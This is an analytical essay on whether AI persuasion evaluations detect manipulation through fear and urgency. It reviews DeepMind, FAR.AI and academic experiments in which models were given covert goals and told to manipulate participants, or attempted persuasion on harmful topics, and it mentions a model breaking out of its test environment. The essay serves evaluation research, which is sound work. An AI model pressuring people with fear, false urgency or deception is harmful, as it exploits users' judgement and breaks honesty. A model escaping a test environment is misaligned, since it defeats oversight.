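# Testing whether AI persuasion evaluations capture manipulation through fear and urgency

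## What persuasion evaluations measure, and how fear and urgency differ from argument

A persuasion evaluation is an experiment that measures how far an AI system can change what people believe or do. Developers run these experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because fraudsters and propagandists could use a model that is good at changing minds. In the usual design, a participant rates how much they agree with a statement, discusses it with the model and rates it again, and the experimenter reports the difference between the two ratings.

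That design suits some conversations better than others. Suppose a chatbot argues over five turns that a government should replace farm subsidies with cash payments, and a participant moves from 40 to 62 on a scale from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully for). The 22-point rise is a fair record of what happened. Now suppose a chatbot posing as a bank tells a customer that thieves will empty her account within ten minutes unless she moves her savings to a "safe" account, and she does. If an experimenter asked her before and after the conversation whether it is wise to send savings to an account that a stranger has named, she might answer 3 both times, even though she sent her savings to one in between.

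Asking whether she believes the account is in danger would detect more. That belief jumps during those ten minutes, and a researcher who asked then would see the change. By the next morning she has spoken to her real bank and no longer believes the account is in danger, but the money has not come back. A before-and-after belief scale can therefore miss an action if the belief it measures did not change, and it cannot record an action the person later regrets.

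Some researchers measure actions as well as beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured participants' beliefs on a 0–100 scale before and after at least five turns of chat, then offered them actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The study did not measure whether participants later regretted these actions, because they took place at the end of the same session.

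The quantity that matters for the bank message is the pressure effect, which is the extra harmful compliance that fear or urgency produces compared with the same request made calmly. Measuring it requires defining terms carefully, because "manipulation", "fear" and "urgency" each cover several things that can occur separately.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them.

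Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options. If the chatbot's operator really controlled the account and threatened to empty it, the message would be coercive, and the customer would be reasoning correctly about a bad choice. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as the fake bank does.

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, whereas EU law lists manipulative and deceptive techniques side by side. Under the first approach, a model that calmly tells a lie counts as manipulative even though it has frightened nobody. If an experimenter compares a frightening lie with a calm truth, the result mixes the effects of fear and deception. To isolate the effect of fear, the experimenter has to give both groups the same false claim.

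### When frightening someone counts as manipulation

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat in order to persuade someone to believe or do something. People disagree about whether every fear appeal is manipulative.

One view is that appealing to fear is manipulative in itself, because respecting people means giving them reasons to weigh, and fear persuades by other means. The opposing view is that fear is often part of how people reason about danger. A driver who learns that the brakes have failed and feels nothing has not fully taken in the news. On this second view, a fear appeal is wrong only when something is wrong with the fear or with how the speaker uses it. The philosopher Robert Noggle's idea that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", which Akbulut and colleagues adopt, fits the second view fairly well, because fear of a real and serious danger is not obviously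 a fault.

The two views disagree about truthful warnings. A chatbot that tells a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance immediately, because they may be having a heart attack, will frighten the user, and that fear is appropriate. An evaluator who counts all fear as manipulative will mark the answer down, and a developer who trains a model to improve its score on that evaluation will make it worse at warning people.

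The difficulty appears in how researchers label tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in chatbot replies, including appeals to fear and a sense of "false urgency or scarcity". The urgency label specifies that the urgency must be false, but the fear label doesn't specify that the fear must be unfounded. A grader who relied only on the names would therefore mark a true warning as manipulative if it appealed to fear, but would not penalise a reply for mentioning a real deadline.

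The definition of manipulation used here follows the second view, so it needs a way to tell acceptable fear appeals from manipulative ones. Three tests are available, but each has difficulty with a particular case.

Under one test, a fear appeal is manipulative if it exaggerates how likely, how bad or how near the threat is. This is the easiest test to apply because an evaluator can check the message against facts. But suppose a chatbot sells home insurance by describing one real house fire in great detail, down to the child's bedroom, and then gives the correct odds of a fire. The customer buys cover worth much less than its price. The message passes the test because it exaggerated nothing, even though the description influenced the customer in a way the odds alone would not have.

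Under the irrelevance criterion, an appeal is manipulative if the emotion has nothing to do with the choice. This covers a chatbot that frightens a user about street crime and then asks them to buy a magazine subscription, but not the bank message. Although the threat in that message does not exist, fear of losing one's savings is relevant to deciding where to keep them. A designer who relied on relevance alone would therefore classify one of the most common patterns of fraud as non-manipulative.

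Under the bypassed-reasoning test, an appeal is manipulative if it works without the person's judgement or by weakening it. This test comes closest to the definition of manipulation itself. But it would wrongly count a passer-by's shout of "Car!" as manipulative, because the pedestrian jumps before thinking, even though the pedestrian is grateful for the warning. The test can also miss manipulation, since a careful victim may read a fake bank's message twice, think through the consequences and pay, having reasoned well from a false premise.

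Another question is whether manipulation has to be hidden. The philosopher Michael Klenk titled a 2022 article "(Online) manipulation: Sometimes hidden, always careless", and "always careless" suggests looking at whether the speaker cares if the listener has good reasons. Secrecy is a poor guide to manipulation through fear and urgency, since a countdown clock is in plain sight and may still hurry people who know what it is for.

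None of these tests is enough alone, and it is better to record their answers separately than to merge them into one verdict. Someone who knows the facts can judge accuracy and relevance from the transcript, but judging whether the message bypassed the listener's reasoning requires evidence of its effect on the listener. The best such evidence is a fall in discrimination, which is how well a person tells good offers from bad ones.

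### Fear, arousal, stress and time

Psychologists call an emotion integral when it comes from the decision itself and incidental when it comes from somewhere else. The bank customer's fear is integral because it concerns the savings she is deciding about. If someone chooses between two pensions just after watching a frightening film, the fear left over from the film is incidental.

It is convenient for experimenters to frighten participants with a film and then have them talk to a calm chatbot. This design tests whether people who are already frightened are easier to persuade, which is worth knowing because people do come to chatbots worried about a diagnosis or a debt. However, it does not test whether a chatbot can persuade people by frightening them. Applying results about carried-over fear to the bank message would require a further argument, because the threat, the feeling and the request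 in that message all concern the same money.

Five other things tend to arrive together in a scam, and people often call all of them "pressure".

| Term | Meaning | How it can come apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | An unpleasant response to a perceived threat | A smoker's quiet worry about a scan next month |
| Arousal | How activated a person is, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant | Excitement at news of a lottery win |
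| Acute stress | A short bodily and mental response to a demand or threat, lasting minutes to about an hour | A racing heart that continues after a speech is over |
| Time limit | A real restriction on how long a person has to decide | A form that closes after 60 seconds without having announced it |
| Claimed urgency | A statement that there is little time, whether or not it is true | "Today only", on an offer that returns tomorrow |

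The bank message contains a fear appeal and a claim of urgency. It probably produces some fear and arousal, and acute stress in some people. But it sets no real time limit, and a customer who waits more than ten minutes loses nothing. People therefore have time to check the story but choose not to use it. An experimenter who copies the scam by closing the payment page after ten minutes creates a different situation, because someone who wants to check the story may not have time to finish.

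These distinctions also affect how to interpret a rise in compliance. Rushed people may become worse at telling good offers from bad (lower discrimination, measured as d′), or they may say yes more readily to everything (a shift in response bias, measured as c). Similarly, if a frightening message gets more payments than a calm one, the cause could be the threat itself or the arousal that any exciting message would produce. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the frightening message with an exciting but pleasant one.

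A message written to frighten people may not frighten them. For example, a participant who knows that the money at stake is imaginary may find a countdown funny. A study of fear or urgency therefore needs a treatment check, which is a measurement of whether participants felt the intended fear or time pressure. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a null result means that fear made no difference or that participants weren't afraid.

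### Propensity, efficacy and construct validity

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, as the share of its replies that contained at least one of their eight cues. They measured efficacy, which is how much a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, by comparison with people who had read information cards instead of talking to a model. They link propensity to process harm, the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's judgement whether or not the attempt succeeds, and efficacy to outcome harm.

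In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. This gives little support for using either measure in place of the other, even though counting cues in transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting people. Efficacy also does not show how a model succeeded, since a participant who changed position may have been responding to a good argument, a scare or both. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy for this reason.

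A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. An evaluation of manipulation can fall short by omitting the conditions under which many frauds succeed. If every participant sits calmly at home with nothing at stake and no time limit, a reassuring score doesn't show how the model would perform under those conditions. An evaluation can also measure something other than manipulation. A strict time limit lowers the scores of slow readers, whatever the model says to them. In the large political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that the DeepMind researchers review, the number of facts a model supplied was one of the main influences on how persuasive it was. A model could do very well on such a test by being informative, and calling that result "manipulation" would be a mistake even if the statistics were sound.

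A separate question is ecological validity, or whether a test resembles the situations people really face. Akbulut and colleagues concede that an online study in which nobody comes to real harm is not very lifelike. They have a similar worry about tests with simulated participants, where a language model plays the person being influenced, because these tests are only as good as the simulation. Making a test more lifelike soon raises ethical problems. Review committees commonly ask whether a study stays within minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than in daily life or routine examinations, and a convincing message about stolen savings may exceed that limit.

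### Who asks for these tests

Much of the demand for persuasion evaluations comes from regulators and AI companies' own safety policies, which define a bad result differently.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is a ban and not a testing requirement. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

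1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

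The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems does not require intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces this to the drafting, when lawmakers extended the ban to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either, since the European Commission includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The Commission's examples include background sounds or images that raise anxiety until people act in ways that seriously harm them, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

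The fourth condition narrows the ban most. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes significant harm as including "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests". Losing all of one's savings plainly qualifies, but losing part of a three-dollar bonus in a study does not, and no ethics committee would let a researcher take participants' savings. A test can therefore show at most an impaired decision that would be likely to cause serious harm outside the laboratory. That evidence is still useful because the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and breaches of the ban carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a company.

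The Commission says that research into people's responses to deceptive AI stimuli falls outside the Act when the system exists solely for research, and that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before release. Testing under real-world conditions has no such general exemption, and ethical and data protection rules apply throughout. The ban's conditions remain just as strict. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, a guide to Article 5 as it stood in September 2026, lists the same requirements and warns against reading the provision as a ban on "manipulative AI" in general.

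The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does call for an assessment of manipulation. Providers of the most advanced models can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. A scenario in which a model frightens people into handing over their savings would fit this process, provided the harm reached a systemic scale.

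*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and the latest version the company lists, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional harm at severe scale. The company labels the level exploratory and does not quantify "substantially".

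The wording usefully covers behaviour as well as belief, but it could miss manipulation through fear and urgency when the harm is less than severe. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels in other domains to catch harm that is significant but not severe, and did not add one for manipulation. A model that was very good at ten-minute frauds would therefore reach the threshold only if the total losses were severe.

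OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without saying which criterion they failed. It instead handles them through rules for model behaviour, bans on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

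OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 partly to meet the EU Code, has since brought manipulation back in a weaker form. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and mainly discusses influence operations and election interference. It sets no risk tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than evaluations before it. This argument has some force for influence operations, because a campaign consists of many accounts acting together, which a test of one conversation will not show. The argument is weaker for fraud, because a single conversation can do the damage and monitoring can find the pattern only after it has reached the first victims.

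In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was on the way, because of cyber capabilities and a model that had broken out of its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the existing framework, in which persuasion is not a tracked risk.

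## Checking whether an existing evaluation could detect fear or urgency

Suppose a company reports that its new model is no better at manipulating people than the last one. Before applying that result to the fake bank message, readers need to know whether the experiment would have come out differently if frightening people worked. If the model never frightened a participant, the company would have got the same result however effective fear is.

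An auditor can use six questions to check whether an existing evaluation could detect fear or urgency. Most of the answers are usually in the methods section and the researchers' instructions to the model.

### The audit checklist

1. May the model use fear or urgency? Researchers steer a model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the conversation. They can demand pressure, allow it or rule it out, and sometimes they rule out only part of it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment on economic misconceptions, the researchers told ChatGPT to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible, but not to fabricate evidence or deceive. A model that obeyed could frighten someone with a true statement but could not invent a deadline. An auditor should read transcripts too, because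 a model that is free to apply pressure may never do so.

2. Do the researchers measure how participants feel? This is the treatment check. It needs a question about fear, or about feeling rushed, close to the moment of decision. A rating of how convincing the chatbot was is no substitute.

3. Do they control how long participants have to decide? Recording decision times is the minimum. To test a time limit, researchers have to impose one on some participants, chosen at random, and not on others.

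4. Does saying yes cost the participant anything? People who can agree for free have little reason to resist, so their agreement is weak evidence about what they would do with their savings.

5. Do the researchers return to the choice later? Repeating a belief rating after a month shows how much of the change has lasted. To learn about regret, they have to ask people whether they would do the same again, or let them undo it.

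6. Can they tell a harmful yes from a sensible one? They can if they know which offers are good and include some of each kind. Suppose a frightening message raises acceptance of bad offers from 20% to 40%. If acceptance of good offers also rises, from 60% to 80%, people have become readier to say yes to anything. If it stays at 60%, they have become worse at telling good offers from bad.

Some of these answers matter more than others. If nobody applied pressure, the study cannot detect the effect of pressure, whatever its other strengths. A missing treatment check matters most when a study finds no effect. If the action was free or there was no follow-up, the result still holds but is harder to apply to fraud.

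### The main designs and their results

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a chatbot argues and people rate their opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting plenty of facts. Relative to a control group, the instruction to present facts moved opinion by 10.6 points, and an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3.

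*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to real elections. The 2,306 people who completed the US experiment discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Those who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump model. The corresponding figure for Trump was 2.2 points. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025, between 6 and 10 points depending on the candidate.

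In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026), American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model argued against it for three rounds. The first experiment, with 1,290 participants, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the standard version, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. When the researchers forbade the model to use evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Roughly halving the length of the replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, but these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points. In a second experiment, with 903 participants, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat.

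Two other projects measured actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign real petitions. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. In the first experiment, participants whom a model had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

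The other is a company's own safety test. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company checked the model against its threshold for harmful manipulation. Of 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had a greater effect than the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

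We can be less confident in the comparison between the two Gemini models than in the comparison with flashcards. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that the estimated odds of a "sentiment flip" more than doubled from the older model to the newer, but that the error bars span almost the whole chart. They think the newer model probably is more persuasive. The data are also consistent with no increase, but a company that finds "no significant difference" with so few people has not shown that two models are equally safe.

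The same team, led by Kowal at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, had earlier built a test that needs no human participants. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) asked models to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitements to kidnapping. A second model played the user, and a third judged whether each message contained an attempt to persuade. The test measures how often models try to persuade, not how well they succeed. In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, a comparatively cautious model, tried to persuade the user in around 30% of the most harmful cases.

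In the February 2026 update, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them. Gemini's rate depended heavily on the prompt and the reasoning effort. It fell to 75% when Kowal and colleagues deleted two sentences from the prompt, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. It fell from about 90% to about 25% when they switched the model from low to high reasoning effort. Rates also rose and fell across successive Gemini releases, so none of these numbers reliably predicts a later model's rate.

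### Applying the checklist

None of these designs had models frighten or rush some participants and not others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, a model told simply to be persuasive could have tried using fear. But the researchers did not assign fear as a strategy, so their comparisons cannot isolate its effect.

Lin and colleagues gave their models much less room to use fear or urgency. They told them to be "subtle, positive, respectful", and kept nearly the same wording in the version that banned facts. They had two language models look for 27 persuasion strategies in the conversations. The list includes stirring up anger and "being pushy" but not fear, so a reply that frightened a voter would have been recorded under another label.

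The no-facts version of the conspiracy experiment came closer to testing fear or urgency, because Costello and colleagues banned evidence and reasoning without requiring a pleasant tone. The model used analogies, stories and sympathy instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the believer's emotions and invited them to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. This tests soft emotional appeals rather than threats.

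In the petition study, one of the eight strategies aimed to produce empathy and moral outrage. Another led people to imagine regretting inaction, which is probably the closest to a fear appeal in any of these experiments. The only strategy description that mentions urgency is the one for presenting facts. The model was supposed to argue for the "importance and urgency of the cause", so this strategy is not a calm comparison.

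Google gave its model the option of using a set of manipulative mechanisms. The description of the test does not name them, but the related experiment by Akbulut and colleagues included appeals to fear and false urgency, so this design may well have allowed both. Its weakness is the comparison group, because people who chatted with Gemini, unlike those who read flashcards, had a conversation, received different facts and may have encountered manipulation. To separate these effects, Google would have needed a third group whose chatbot could argue but not manipulate.

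Only the petition study has something like a treatment check. After the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced the response each strategy was meant to produce, and most strategies produced it. A study of fear could use the same kind of rating directly.

A scare might also have failed in some of these settings because participants were forewarned. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Forewarning may not matter much for factual arguments, since belief still fell by 9.1 points when Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds. It could matter far more for a fake emergency, because someone who expects a persuasion attempt has good reason to suspect that the emergency is staged.

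In all the experiments, conversations lasted several minutes, and none of the researchers describe giving participants a deadline for the decision. Any costs to participants were small. In the first petition experiment, for example, persuasion raised donations to the sponsoring organisation by an average of £0.08.

Some researchers followed up with their participants. In the opinion experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Most of the change had faded even though it came from ordinary political argument, so an evaluator cannot treat fading as a sign that someone was frightened into a belief. About 84% of the US voters completed a follow-up. These follow-ups tracked attitudes, and no participant had made a sacrifice that they could regret.

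Harmful agreement is hardest to distinguish from sensible agreement in politics, because there is no agreed right answer on farm subsidies or whom to vote for. Conspiracy theories are easier because researchers can check many of them, although a participant whom a model talks out of believing in a real conspiracy has been misled. Kowal and colleagues sorted their statements by harmfulness in advance, so they can distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything, but this describes the model's judgement rather than the user's.

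| Design | Fear or urgency allowed? | Feelings measured? | Decision time controlled? | Cost of saying yes | Later follow-up? | Harmful yes identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Possible under some prompts, never assigned | None reported | No | None | Attitudes after a month | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Discouraged by the required tone | None reported | No | None | Yes, in the US | No |
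| Costello and colleagues | Possible without facts, not requested | None reported | No | None | No | Partly, if the theory is checkable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Outrage and regret, not fear | Yes, after the chat | No | Contact details, small donations | No | No |
| Google | Probably, as an option | None reported | No | Petition or donation | None reported | No |
| Kowal and colleagues | Possible, not scored | No human participants | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Harmful topics labelled in advance |

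### Do facts do most of the work?

A defender of these evaluations could accept every entry in the table and still think the tests are good enough. Researchers repeatedly find that AI is persuasive because of the facts it presents. If facts account for most of the persuasive effect, a test built on arguments captures most of the danger, and adding fear would raise serious ethical problems while providing little information.

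Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that this number explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across their conditions. They also trained a model to predict which replies would change opinions and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This procedure would have favoured threats if any candidates had contained threats that changed opinions. Among the open models, it raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the number of claims by about one per conversation. In the conspiracy experiment, belief fell further when the model's first message relied more on evidence and sources, but not when it relied more on stories or empathy. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited the facts.

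In the election results, Lin and colleagues found that removing facts made a clear difference to stated vote choice for only one of the four Canadian and Polish candidates. Support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a normal conversation and by 2.5 after one without facts. Costello and colleagues describe the election results more broadly, as showing that models became far less persuasive without facts.

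The larger problem for the defence is that facts were compared with fairly gentle methods. They were more persuasive than storytelling, moral reframing and sympathetic listening. This is good evidence about gentle persuasion, but it leaves open how facts would compare with a convincing threat to someone's savings.

A message can frighten people by making factual claims. "Thieves have your password" and "your account will be empty in ten minutes" can both be checked, so a researcher who counts claims would score the bank message as rich in information. A high count also doesn't mean that the claims are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Even if researchers find that claims drive persuasion, some of those claims may therefore work because they are frightening.

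The petition study is the most direct challenge, because facts lost their advantage when people had to act. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures, at 16.2 percentage points compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), but learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15).

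Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). These estimates are imprecise because the first rests on only 15 conditions and the second on only 8 strategies. Their standard 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, respectively. The results are a good reason not to assume that attitude tests predict action, but they do not show that the two are unrelated.

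They also do not show that fear works. Stirring empathy and outrage was not among the top three strategies for getting signatures, and the best and worst of the eight strategies were only 7.5 points apart. The choice of tactic may matter little for an action that takes little effort, once someone is listening.

The petition study is more relevant to fraud than the opinion studies because its effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while its effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not. Like those supporters, a bank customer already wants the outcome, in her case safe savings, and the fraudster only has to get her to act on that wish. If fraud usually works this way, it depends on getting people to act on what they already want, which tests of how well a model changes minds don't measure.

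Evaluations that pay participants for their attention also can't measure whether fear or urgency helps a message get noticed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. That limits the risk from political chatbots, since few people will volunteer to spend nine minutes on tax policy. It is less of an obstacle for a message that says someone is emptying your bank account, because alarm may be what gets people to read it.

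The claim that facts drive attitude change in calm conversations is well supported, but for now it is only a guess that argument-based tests capture most manipulation. An experiment could settle this by giving two groups the same false claim and the same harmful request, but using a frightening message with only one group. The guess would be right if a check confirmed that the message frightened people and harmful compliance still hardly rose, in a sample large enough to rule out a worrying increase. There would also be a good practical case for argument-based tests if they ranked models in the same order as pressure tests, since a developer could then use the cheaper test to compare models.

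The critics would be right if the frightened group complied much more often than the calm group but believed the claim no more strongly, because a belief scale would not detect the difference in compliance. If fear instead raised compliance by making the threat more believable, a well-timed question about the threat would detect the change in belief.

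## Experiments in which AI systems put emotional pressure on people

Some experiments resemble the fake bank message more closely than the argument-based ones do. In these, researchers told models to manipulate people, gave models hidden aims that worked against the user, or reworded messages to make them more emotional.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these projects, which consisted of nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, investing and health) and three countries (the US, the UK and India).

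The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The manipulation group chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as getting the person to prefer a riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues to achieve it. The goal-only group chatted with a model that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. That model was also instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The card group read six information cards instead of chatting with a model.

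The cards were one-sided too. For example, if the researchers wanted to steer someone towards the risky fund, that person read three cards praising it and three criticising the stable one.

In the investing experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one of which was more effective but riskier. The funds, supplements and non-profits were all fictitious, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not look up the non-profits. This makes the experiments less useful for studying urgency, because one way that rushing people could work is by stopping them from checking a story, and here nobody in any group could check.

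The eight manipulative cues were:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false urgency or scarcity
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- "othering and maligning", or turning someone against a group
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception or memory

The full definition of "false urgency" covers any attempt to pressure someone into a decision by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. Despite the name, a chatbot that presses a user to file a tax return before a real midnight deadline could meet it. The definition of "appeals to fear" is narrower than its name suggests, because it requires the speaker to exaggerate a real danger or invent one. A truthful warning doesn't count.

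### How far beliefs and actions changed

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Take the investors whose first choice went against the direction in which the researchers wanted to push them. In the manipulation group, 327 of them moved most of their money to the other fund and 175 did not. In the card group, 153 did and 282 did not. The odds ratio is:

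(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 1.869 / 0.543 = 3.44

The 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 4.51, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. About 65% of people in the manipulation group switched, compared with 35% of the card group, which makes them a little less than twice as likely to switch. The 3.44 figure is larger because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

An odds ratio also depends on how well the cards worked. Among people who already leaned the model's way, the researchers counted how many moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. In finance, 49% of the manipulation group did so, compared with 17% of the card group, giving an odds ratio of 4.76. In health, the figures were 59% and 58%, giving an odds ratio of 1.04. The ratio was lower in health mainly because the cards worked better there. The health cards were presented as reviews from focus groups,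 and the researchers suggest that participants may have found these more appealing than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

The effects on actions were smaller. These percentages come from the published counts:

| Action | Manipulation group | Goal-only group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign a petition (policy) | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| Gave up bonus money as a donation (policy) | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
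| Asked to speak to a financial adviser | 19.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Asked to speak to a health adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

The chat groups differed significantly from the card group only for the petition and the investment stake. The manipulation group did not differ significantly from the goal-only group in any row.

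These actions are also hard to call harmful. In the US and UK, participants who staked an extra dollar or pound on their plan would double it if the plan gained more than 5%, get it back if the plan stayed roughly level, and lose half if the plan fell by more than 5%. That bet loses money on average only if a fall is more than twice as likely as a gain, so someone who took it may have been reasoning well. Asking to see a financial adviser is, if anything, protective.

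The most useful comparison for evaluating manipulation is between the manipulation group and the goal-only group, because both talked with a model that had been given a goal. In finance, 65% of the manipulation group switched funds, compared with 62% of the goal-only group. The counts give a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 9 percentage points for that difference, so the instruction to manipulate may have had no effect or a modest one. It detectably affected three of the six measures of belief, one in finance and both in health. The largest gap was in health, where 55% of the manipulation group switched supplements, compared with 41% of the goal-only group.

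Even that gap may not come from emotional pressure. Participants in the health experiments rated the goal-only model 2.71 out of 5 for helpfulness and 2.78 for knowledge, compared with 3.16 and 3.32 for the manipulative model. The goal-only model may have done worse because it was less helpful and informative. The manipulative prompt also asked for a whole set of manipulative cues, while the goal-only prompt banned deception, so comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of fear.

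*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, gives the example of a model that uses fear to pressure someone into a bad decision about their health. The experiments provide little evidence about that case. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so there is no published figure for how often the model tried to frighten anyone about a supplement.

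### How reliably a model can count manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies to the manipulation group and 8.8% of replies to the goal-only group (both rates were higher when another model played the participant). The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning.

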